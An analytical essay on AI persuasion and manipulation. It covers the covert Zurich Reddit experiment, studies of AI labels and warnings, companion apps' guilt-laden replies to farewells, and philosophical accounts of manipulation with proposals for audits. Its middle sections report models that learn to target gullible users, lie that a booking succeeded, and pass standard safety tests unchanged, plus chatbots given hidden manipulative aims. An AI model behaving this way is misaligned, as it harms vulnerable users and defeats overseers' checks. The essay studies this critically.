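Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some comments were generic, some imitated the forum's style, and some were tailored to the member's age, gender and politics, as far as public posts revealed them. The researchers did not disclose that AI had written the comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor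 and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports, from a preliminary write-up, that human commenters earned a delta about 3% of the time, while the AI earned one three to six times as often, with tailored comments reaching 18%. The university at first told the forum's moderators that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the study's importance, but it later said that the researchers had decided not to publish, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) recorded. The figures were therefore not peer reviewed, though they need checking. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder counts 137 deltas, which would be 29% of the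 478, far above the best rate claimed, so the count presumably includes comments that the analysis left out. Users also award deltas publicly, on a forum that rewards open-mindedness, and nobody checked whether their changes of mind lasted.

The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. The Washington Post (2025) reported that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, as a study of using AI to reduce political polarisation. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but maintained that the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research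 ethics she had seen. The moderators objected most to the lack of consent. They had helped other researchers who asked first, and they said people did not come to the forum to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented on.

Users of r/ChangeMyView must have known that commenters were trying to persuade them, since they had asked for it, so a rule requiring only a notice of persuasive intent would have told them nothing new. The researchers hid who was speaking, how the system had chosen its approach, and that the conversation was an experiment. The invented life stories were also lies, and they mattered because the forum treats personal experience as evidence. The study had no group that knew it was talking to an AI, so it cannot show how much of the effect, if any, depended on the concealment.

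Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, identified a different harm. She asked whether people who had been able to debate and perhaps change their minds on the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots. People who suspect that any stranger's story may be invented have good reason to stop listening to strangers, which harms shared deliberation even if no AI ever changes anyone's opinion.

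### What labels do to persuasion

If a message persuades because its source is hidden, telling people that an AI wrote it should weaken it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were led to think that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. On average, support rose by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. Compared with the human label, it lowered the effect by about one point, which could easily be chance. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Older readers moved about three points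 less when told that an AI was the author than when they thought a human expert was.

The messages were dry and factual, and few people had firm views on their subjects. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers find such writing credible whoever wrote it, and that a label might weaken a message more if it sounded personal. A Reddit account presented as a rape survivor's would presumably lose most of its authority if it were labelled as AI.

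AI labels seem to work no better in conversations than on single messages, though conversation gives a persuader more opportunity. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, participants whose chatbot carried an AI label moved 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for those who saw no label. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of the labelled group remembered the label afterwards. The label did not make them feel noticeably more manipulated or significantly more alert to persuasion.

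Earlier findings are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a controlled experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label than when they seemed to come from a human. In another experiment, the penalty was minimal for messages matched to the reader's personality. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier evidence that how persuasive people find an argument need not match whether it changes their views. Similarly, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered how accurate people thought the content was but had limited effects beyond that.

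More pointed warnings also change people's opinions of the speaker more than they change its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a system that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A plain AI label had no measurable effect on what people thought of the system. Warning them that it was sycophantic lowered their trust in it slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. The warning did not change how understood and cared for they felt.

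A notice of persuasive intent has worked better at least once. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, it roughly halved the shift on policy questions, though it did not halve the effect on conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts*. On Strudler's definition, these results give some indication of how much of each effect was manipulation. About half of the influence on policy views seems to have depended on people not having been warned, while the influence on conspiracy beliefs mostly did not. An inspector could test any system by comparing its influence with and without the notice, and the persuader would not have to admit to manipulation.

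A large drop in persuasion in this comparison could reflect suspicion as much as trickery, because people who have been warned may discount good arguments along with bad ones. A developer could also train a system with the notice switched on until it persuaded people just as well as before. The inspector would then see no drop and would not know whether the system had become more honest or better at getting past a warning.

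### Who hides what in the six cases

| Case | That there is influence | How it works | What it is for | What a guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friend's open argument | Open | Open | Open | Allowed |
| 2. Teacher's praise and repetition | Hidden from the child | Hidden from the child | Hidden from the child | Allowed |
| 3. Soft-drink advertisement | Open | Partly hidden | Open | Allowed |
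| 4. "Lonely" companion chatbot | Mostly open | Mostly open | May be hidden | Forbidden |
| 5. Adviser who selects true facts | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Forbidden |
| 6. Far abler tutor | Open | Beyond the pupil | Open | Disputed |

The hidden-influence account handles the case of the adviser very well, which rules against lying and against bypassing reason don't cover. The listener thinks the adviser is working for him when it is working for somebody else.

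The teacher seems to fail the test, because small children cannot easily become aware of how praise influences them. A sensible rule would require openness with parents instead, and teachers already more or less explain to parents how they run a classroom. The same rule would require the maker of a talking toy to tell parents what the toy was training their children to want. The advertisement passes if viewers need only recognise an attempt to sell them something, but it may not if they must also understand the method.

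The chatbot is more worrying. Its user can see that the remark is meant to keep him talking, and probably that it is meant to make him feel guilty. He may not know that the chatbot's maker earns more when he stays longer, or that it kept the remark after testing because the remark kept other people online. A company could fix that by saying on the sign-up page that the app encourages long conversations, and then continue exactly as before.

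### When the method is beyond the audience

The definition depends on what a person could easily find out by trying. That is a fair standard for human persuaders, because most adults can spot flattery and loaded questions once they look. A superhuman persuader might use patterns from millions of earlier conversations to choose each example and when to present it. No listener could reconstruct those choices. Everything such a system said would then count as covert influence, including the tutor's honest lesson, because the pupil cannot easily find out why that explanation convinced him.

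Defenders can point out that Susser and colleagues also require the manipulator to exploit a weakness, which an honest tutor does not do. That requirement would exclude the tutor, but concealment would no longer distinguish the tutor from the manipulator, since both use methods that the audience cannot follow.

They could also appeal to intention and say that the tutor isn't trying to hide anything. This works for a human teacher. But developers can train an AI by rewarding it whenever people change their minds, and it might simply learn what works without the developers or the system intending to hide its methods. If manipulation requires an intention to hide, such a system could steer people in ways they would never discover without counting as manipulative.

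If disclosing the aim were enough to avoid manipulation, a system could announce that it works for a mining company and wants people to oppose a bill, then use whatever moved each listener most. Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency* were notified of persuasive intent, yet they moved almost as far as people had when professional canvassers gave no such notice in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the studies differed.

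A compromise would be to make the system explain its methods on request. The explanation would have to be short enough to read, so it would leave out nearly everything, and the system would choose what to leave out. A listener who accepted it would be relying on the persuader's own account of how it was influencing him, and might feel reassured when he ought to remain on his guard.

### Disclosures worth requiring

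Some disclosures remain useful because they concern facts about the arrangement that anyone can understand, however clever the persuader is.

A rule could require an AI to identify itself and forbid it to make up a human biography. On present evidence, this would barely make the AI less persuasive, but it would let people decide whom they want to talk to and help forums like r/ChangeMyView keep the trust they depend on. An inspector with access to an operator's records could check the identities its accounts claim. Unregistered operators are much harder to find. The Zurich accounts posted for four months on a forum whose rules prohibited them.

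The adviser in case 5 calls for a different disclosure, stating whom the system works for and what result it is meant to produce. A stated purpose is easy to fake, so inspectors would need to compare it with the contracts, the system's written instructions and the rewards used in training. The rewards matter most, because a company could train the system to increase sales without mentioning sales in its instructions, and users would still be dealing with a sales agent.

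Operators could also disclose when a system tailors its arguments to personal information, and let users see which information it used. Logs would record the data that went into a reply, but not what the system inferred from the way a person writes.

A notice of persuasive intent is easy to provide, and at least one good experiment supports it. It should appear during the conversation, when the listener needs it, and only if the system is meant to promote a side. If every chatbot always displayed the notice, listeners could not use it to tell the mining company's agent from the tutor.

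These duties would suit the organisations that run AI systems better than people in general. A novelist who hopes to change her readers' view of prisons has no duty to tell them so, and a friend planning a surprise party has to mislead the guest. Operators of AI systems already keep most of the necessary records, and an honest operator would lose little by showing them. But even with full compliance, the companion chatbot could still tell its user how lonely it would be without him while displaying an accurate notice.

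## Manipulation as exploiting weaknesses or applying pressure

A chatbot that begs its user to stay may hide nothing from him, and he may reason soundly when he gives in. Many people would still call this manipulation, because the plea pressures him or exploits his loneliness.

### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in a 1986 book on informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In their example, a patient is not convinced that he should take a drug, and his doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. She has not convinced him, and she has not coerced him either, because refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly hard. Faden and her co-authors count such in-between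 cases as manipulation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg ranked ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests.

However, the amount of pressure does not distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. A shop that ends its sale on Friday makes it more expensive to wait, and a friend who says he will be hurt if you miss his wedding makes it harder to stay at home, but neither is obviously manipulating anyone.

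Klenk complains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that nobody has yet explained what it means to pressure someone. In one example, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. In another, Taylor, who hates drinking, lives in a fraternity house because it is cheap and feels he must drink to keep his place. Klenk regards both as clear cases of manipulation, but they have little in common. Mark makes a threat, which brings him close to coercion, while Taylor's housemates may never have mentioned drinking to him.

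In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow first defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure, because he thought it manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he expects will leave the target unable to resist. On this definition the doctor manipulates her patient if she is counting on his timidity. The word "supposed" is useful for a guarantee, because someone who misjudges another person's weakness has still tried to manipulate them. An inspector could ask whether a persuader chose its method because of a weakness it believed the person had.

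Rudinow joins deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses with an "or", which leaves it unclear why the two belong together. A guarantee, like a law, can forbid both without a theory that unites them. But such a theory would help with tactics that fit neither description, and a superhuman persuader might well find some.

### Giving in as a mistake

*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, by Noggle, looked for what pressure and trickery have in common. He defended his answer in a 2025 book and discusses its main elements in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On this account, manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery leads her to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt. Pressure leads her into akrasia, which means acting against her own better judgement. For example, a parent might buy a nagging teenager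 a phone for the sake of peace while still believing she shouldn't. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators can wear down people's resistance to temptation until those people form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

The Mistake Account is attractive as a way to protect deliberation because, if the mistake lies in departing from the parent's own judgement, an inspector need not decide whether the phone was a good idea. The account may also avoid classing pressure as manipulation when it helps people keep their resolutions. In a case from the Stanford entry, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who nags her to stay away is helping her follow her better judgement.

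In his Stanford entry, Noggle concedes that his key claim, that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, may not convince everyone. He refers to doubts raised by Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation has no sharp definition. The intimidated patient illustrates one reason for doubt. If refusing the drug would lose him his doctor's goodwill, he may sensibly judge that taking it is best on the whole. He then acts on that judgement, and it is hard to say what mistake he has made. A defender could reply that the doctor made a small threat and did not manipulate him, but this would give up one of the standard examples of manipulative pressure.

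A very capable system could exploit this gap. Suppose a companion chatbot turns cold for an hour whenever its user mentions meeting friends. Each time, he may reasonably judge that an evening out is not worth the trouble, but together these decisions could leave him with no friends within a year.

### Where weakness comes from

Vulnerability can be lasting, as in young children, people with dementia and people who have been lonely for years, or temporary, as in a grieving recent widow or someone tired and still awake at two in the morning. A system can also create vulnerability through its relationship with the user. When Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role-play, some users reported reactions like grief, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp recall in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

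These differences affect who can know about a weakness and who is responsible for it. A user's age may appear in his account details. His grief may appear only in what he writes to the chatbot, so its operator could have evidence of it before his family does. If he has come to depend on the chatbot, the operator can't defend itself by saying he was already dependent when he started using it. Courts that apply the law of undue influence are similarly wary of people who profit from trust placed in them.

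### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People rarely announce what they have decided to do, so it is hard to tell whether pressure has changed their decision, but a user who says goodbye has announced a decision to leave. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to six companion apps and collected 200 replies from each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

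The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish and would fall to 31% if it were included. No human was trying to leave in these exchanges, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

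The results don't prove that companies designed these replies to keep customers. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a language model playing a possessive lover may well sound possessive even if nobody planned it. But companies that earn money from time spent in the app have little reason to correct it.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then had to send a goodbye message, received one of six replies, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

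| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Readers' intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

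The plea most like the one in case 4 kept people chatting for the shortest time of the five manipulative replies, and guilt did not explain the effect of any of them. One participant answered this plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But these people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough to feel guilty about leaving it. A further experiment with 1,160 people found no difference between five and 15 minutes of earlier conversation, but it tested only the "one more thing" reply and is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

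The most effective reply applied almost no pressure. It aroused curiosity, which is hardly a special weakness. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to quit. A regulator who relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about the cruder tactics.

It is also uncertain whether the people who stayed made a mistake in Noggle's sense. The experimenters had told them to say goodbye, so they had not chosen to leave, and staying another minute and a half to hear one more thing is not plainly against anyone's judgement. In the experiment with 1,160 people, the reply raised curiosity but not how much participants expected to enjoy the conversation, which suggests that it kept them there without offering them much. Evidence from users who had set their own bedtime would be stronger.

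### Learning whom to exploit

Pressure that an app applies to only a few people is much harder for an inspector to find by sampling than pressure it applies to everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a system could learn to apply such selective pressure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by language models.

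In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. The researchers described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had them approve when it encouraged the temptation. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their temptations while treating everybody else properly. It did so even when their descriptions did not explicitly call them gullible. In another setting, where all users rewarded agreement, the model learned to endorse their political views, however extreme.

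Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy largely missed the change. The trained models often scored no worse than before, and the one that had learned to target 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a setting where a booking tool kept failing, the unfiltered model lied that it had booked the trip. The filtered model instead tried to talk users out of going, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as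 good for the user, so someone reading it might have concluded that the model meant well.

The users were simulated, and the researchers scripted the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The models are also small and old by current standards. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how often real users do so. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters. Telling users about the problem may not help much, since warnings that a system was sycophantic barely weakened its influence when researchers tested them in 2026.

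### Hidden aims in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied emotional manipulation with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI, along with tactics such as guilt, fear and flattery. In others, the model had a beneficial hidden aim or none.

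A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that participants moved towards the harmful belief. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but that figure ignores direction and includes conversations without a hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The researchers asked about beliefs only immediately after the conversation, and they avoided high-stakes subjects.

The study also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulative language could predict how far people's beliefs moved. The only measure that did was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, and its correlation with the change was just 0.14. Two trained readers agreed on which tactic a message used in only 55% of the 98 messages they both labelled.

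The detectors could still help catch attempts that fail. The larger problem is influence that needs no recognisable tactic. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which an AI with a hidden aim steered people towards harmful choices nearly as well without explicit psychological strategies as with them. If that result holds generally, banning guilt trips and flattery would prevent some unpleasant conversations, but most of the steering would continue.

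### Pressure and weakness in the six cases

| Case | Pressure | Deception or playing on a weakness | Causing a mistake | What a guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friend's open argument | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Teacher's praise and repetition | Unclear | Forbidden, if a child's wish for approval is a weakness | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3. Soft-drink advertisement | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
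| 4. "Lonely" companion chatbot | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, if he thinks he should go | Forbidden |
| 5. Adviser who selects true facts | Allowed | Forbidden, if selection counts as deception | Forbidden, if the listener is misled | Forbidden |
| 6. Far abler tutor | Allowed | Depends what counts as a weakness | Allowed, if the tutor is right | Disputed |

These accounts handle the companion chatbot better than a rule against hidden influence, because a disclosure on the sign-up page does not excuse exploiting a user's loneliness. An account based only on pressure does not cover the adviser. Rudinow's definition can cover it as a case of deception, but then the part about playing on weaknesses has no bearing on the verdict.

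The teacher relies on the children's wish for approval, and they can hardly resist her. Noggle can allow this, since a child who learns to be honest has not obviously made a mistake. The advertisement is a harder case. A viewer who buys the drink because it reminds him of attractive people may have given that association too much weight, or he may simply like the association. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the targets of advertising to a man beset by demons that made him crave silk shirts or orange squash. Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

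The verdict on the tutor depends on how strong a person has to be before his susceptibility no longer counts as weakness.

### A baseline for ordinary weakness

Among humans, a weakness makes a person easier to influence than most others. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, observes that science and technology have expanded both our knowledge of human vulnerabilities and the methods of exploiting them. A superhuman persuader would expand both much further, and everyone would be weak compared with it. If a weakness is any trait through which a persuader reliably succeeds, then readiness to follow a good argument is also a weakness, and honest tutors exploit it. A guarantee against exploiting weaknesses would have to either forbid such a system to influence anyone or set a level of ordinary human weakness and forbid the system to exploit anything beyond it.

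One possible baseline is a list of protected groups. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act takes this approach, referring to age, disability and social or economic situation. An auditor could create pairs of test accounts that differ only in, say, the user's age, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues made similar comparisons by giving the same simulated user different character traits. But the usual lists omit dependence on a chatbot, grief and tiredness. Companies might also have to collect sensitive information to find out whom the rule protects.

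A guarantee could instead use the average person as its standard. An auditor could run a randomised trial to measure how far the system moves a cross-section of adults, perhaps with a ceiling of 8.3 points, the effect elite debaters had relative to the control group in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But this ceiling would restrict even an honest tutor who changed people's views more than elite debaters do. An average can also hide large effects on small minorities. A message that moved 2% of people by 50 points and nobody else would shift the average by only one point. The auditor could look for uneven effects, since a tactic that works only on unusually fragile people is suspect, but would need about 2,500 participants to include 50 from a group that small.

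The remaining baseline is the user's own behaviour at calmer times. With his permission, an auditor could look for spending limits he set in the morning and broke at midnight, purchases he cancelled the next day, and goodbyes followed by another hour of conversation. This would reveal temporary weaknesses that no list of vulnerable groups covers. It also fits the Mistake Account, because an earlier decision is evidence of what the user thinks he ought to do. But people change their minds for good reasons too, and a guarantee of free deliberation has to leave room for that. The comparison is therefore more useful for time and money than for political or moral convictions.

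An auditor can't use a person's calm behaviour as a baseline if that calm has come to depend on the system. If someone has talked to the system daily for a year, the auditor would need records from before the relationship began or from a break of several weeks, and the most dependent users would be the least willing to take a break. The records are also dangerous, because an unscrupulous operator would want a history of when each customer gives in.

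An auditor can avoid part of the problem by testing how the system responds to signs of weakness, without measuring how weak anyone is. The auditor could give it pairs of conversations that are identical except that one user mentions a bereavement or says he has nobody else to talk to. Some differences in treatment are legitimate, as when a good doctor slows down with a frightened patient and makes it easier to refuse. A rule could therefore let systems become gentler when users seem vulnerable, but forbid them to become more insistent or to recommend more of what their owner sells. The auditor would have to test many different signs, since a system can learn to respond to cues nobody thought of testing.

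A system that pressed equally hard on everybody would pass that test, so a guarantee would also need flat prohibitions. For example, companion apps could be forbidden to try to keep a user who has clearly said goodbye. Auditors could check this with a few hundred scripted farewells, and Flourish's 200 acceptable replies suggest that compliance is feasible. But in three chatbot datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, and a developer could reduce that share further by training the app to end every message with a question.

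## Manipulation as influence that does not follow truth or reasons

A persuader can change someone's decisions without improving them, even while leaving their reasoning intact, hiding nothing and exploiting no weakness. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants justice.

The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. She and the prosecutor know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of his investigation, but he chooses what to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts.

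Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows that a "guilty" report has an even chance of being true, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

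She is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without listening to the prosecutor.

The trick works because Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, requires only that the judge's revised beliefs average out to her original one. In 40 cases she ends up certain of innocence, and in 60 she puts the chance of guilt at one half, for an average of 30%. The prosecutor loses nothing by making her certain in the 40 cases, because she would have acquitted those people anyway. Doing so also lets him raise her suspicion in the other 60 just enough for her to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the same pattern holds much more generally and apply it to lobbyists who fund research and sellers who offer free trials.

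None of the earlier tests would rule out what this prosecutor does. The judge reasons perfectly, she knows how he designed the investigation and why, and he doesn't pressure her. Yet he has gained 60 convictions, half of them of innocent people, without making her any more reliable. Someone who could do the same to voters would control much of what they decided. Some people may still conclude that he hasn't manipulated her, especially as her verdicts are no worse than before.

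Most listeners also know less than this judge about how the evidence they hear was produced. If she believed that the investigation always revealed the truth, when it actually reported "guilty" for everybody, she would convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 were guilty.

### What a sincere persuader leaves out

A persuader can choose which facts to mention, just as the prosecutor chooses which facts to look for. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks the facts don't justify that wariness, so she leaves them out and gives him only reasons she considers sound.

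Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions: the persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim; she sincerely thinks it true and justified; she knows of accurate information that he might count as important evidence against it; she deliberately leaves this information out for fear that it will mislead him; and he has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob, because he would want to judge on everything he considers relevant, and because she is more convincing if she seems to be giving him the whole picture, an advantage she would lose if she told him what she was doing.

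The adviser in case 5 may not meet the sincerity condition, since its owner may not believe the conclusion he is paying for. Breakey accepts that persuaders who fall outside his definition may be equally at fault. The condition about expectations excuses politicians, salespeople and others whom everyone expects to argue one side. It also excuses the prosecutor in the model, because the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing.

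Nobody can mention everything, and Breakey does not blame a speaker who has time only for her best points. He adds that this excuse is weaker in long or repeated conversations. The operator of a chatbot that makes dozens of claims in ten minutes, and talks to the same person again the next day, can hardly say there was no room for one awkward fact. The fact that some selection is inevitable also does not excuse deliberately leaving out a fact because it hurts one's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Massimo Renzo for a similar argument about non-rational influences in general.

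A single omission can make a true statement misleading. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin describes a medical researcher trying to recruit terminally ill patients. He truthfully tells them that a new drug often has serious side effects, but that patients in an earlier study lived twice as long on it as on the standard drug. He does not tell them that this means two months instead of one. Many of them might prefer one fairly comfortable month to two bad ones.

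### Faulty reasons and good reasons

Some philosophers hold that manipulators give people faulty reasons. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones. Noggle's 1996 account extends this to feelings and desires. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with ideal settings, and says that a manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from the settings the manipulator thinks are ideal.

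Philosophers often call this the trickery account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* likens it to the usual account of lying, which focuses on the speaker's departure from what he believes is true. The account also means that Noggle doesn't have to say which beliefs and feelings are right. Anne Barnhill accepts the basic idea but, on Klenk's reading, adds that manipulation must go against the victim's interests.

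The trickery account can explain what is wrong with the researcher, who hopes that desperate patients will give "twice as long" more weight than it deserves. It less easily explains what is wrong with manipulating people by giving them good reasons. Mills herself says that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers" and chooses them for their effect. Gorin points out that such a person will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one.

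Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he tries to earn her trust by giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. Everything he leads her to believe in that time is well supported, yet if she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her from the start. Klenk's example is a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment, a cause she doesn't care about. Barnhill's extra condition makes this case harder to explain as manipulation, because the voters may be better off for having listened.

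Gorin proposes that all manipulators influence people in ways that do not track reasons. An honest persuader who realises that her argument is unsound will usually stop, even if the listener agrees with it, whereas a manipulator will carry on because he only wants agreement. His victim may still end up doing what she has good reason to do, but only by luck.

Gorin separately considers well-meaning manipulators, such as a doctor who frames a statistic for her patient's own good. The doctor chooses her goal based on the patient's reasons and would stop if she learned that the treatment was useless, but she chooses her wording only because it works. Her influence tracks reasons in a way that the liar's advice does not, though less fully than rational persuasion would.

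Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness. He defines a manipulator as someone who uses a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, disregards whether the method reveals any reasons she may have for it, and would have used the same method even if it revealed none. Klenk distinguishes caring about people's reasons from caring about revealing them. A parent or a cafeteria manager may sincerely want what is good for the children and still choose whatever gets them to eat vegetables. Klenk counts both as manipulators, although he suspects that parents of small children are often justified. He also accepts that coercion may turn out to be a kind of manipulation.

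That makes the definition far too broad to use as a prohibition, but it would suit an inspection of AI systems because inspectors would not have to uncover a secret plan. A developer who rewards a system whenever people change their minds, and never checks whether they have learned the reasons for their new view, has disregarded whether the system reveals reasons. Inspectors would find evidence of this in the training records even if everyone at the company meant well.

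### Belief, truth and sensitivity

These accounts suggest three standards an inspector could apply to a persuader: what it believes, whether its message is true, and whether the message would differ if the facts did.

Mills and Noggle judge whether someone is manipulating by what that person believes. This is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it also excuses a fanatic who believes every word he says. It is unclear how an inspector would establish what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. An owner who wanted to spread a doctrine could also train a system on texts that support it until the system's answers were as consistent as any believer's.

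If truth is the standard, the inspector can ignore the persuader's mind and check whether what people come to believe is true. But a doctor who relied on the best study available and turned out to be wrong would then count as a manipulator, and Gorin's liar would not count as one during his first two months.

Under a standard of sensitivity to the facts, the doctor would not count as manipulative, because she would have given different advice if the study had come out the other way. The politician would count as manipulative if she would have made the same speeches about a healthy environment as about a damaged one. Like Gorin's account, this standard depends on what the persuader would have done in other circumstances, but an inspector can test that by changing the circumstances and watching, without knowing the motive.

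### Putting a number on sensitivity

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a persuader argues for it in either case. The persuader convinces 80% of listeners when the claim is true and 75% when it is false. If 100 people hear a true claim and 100 hear a false one, 80 come to believe something true and 75 something false. Someone who is convinced should therefore put the probability that the claim is true at 80 out of 155, or about 0.52, so being convinced gives her almost no evidence that it is true. If the persuader had convinced only 10% of listeners when the claim was false, the probability would be 80 out of 90, or about 0.89.

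In general, if *p* is the probability that the claim was true to begin with, *a* the success rate for true claims and *b* the success rate for false ones, then

probability that a claim is true, given that it convinced someone = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The ratio *a/b* measures how far success depends on the truth, and is about 1.07 for the first persuader and 8 for the second. Being more persuasive does not in itself lower the ratio. A clumsy salesman who convinces 8% of customers when his product works and 7.5% when it doesn't scores as badly as the first persuader. A tutor who convinces nearly everybody can score very well, provided they hardly ever convince anyone of something false.

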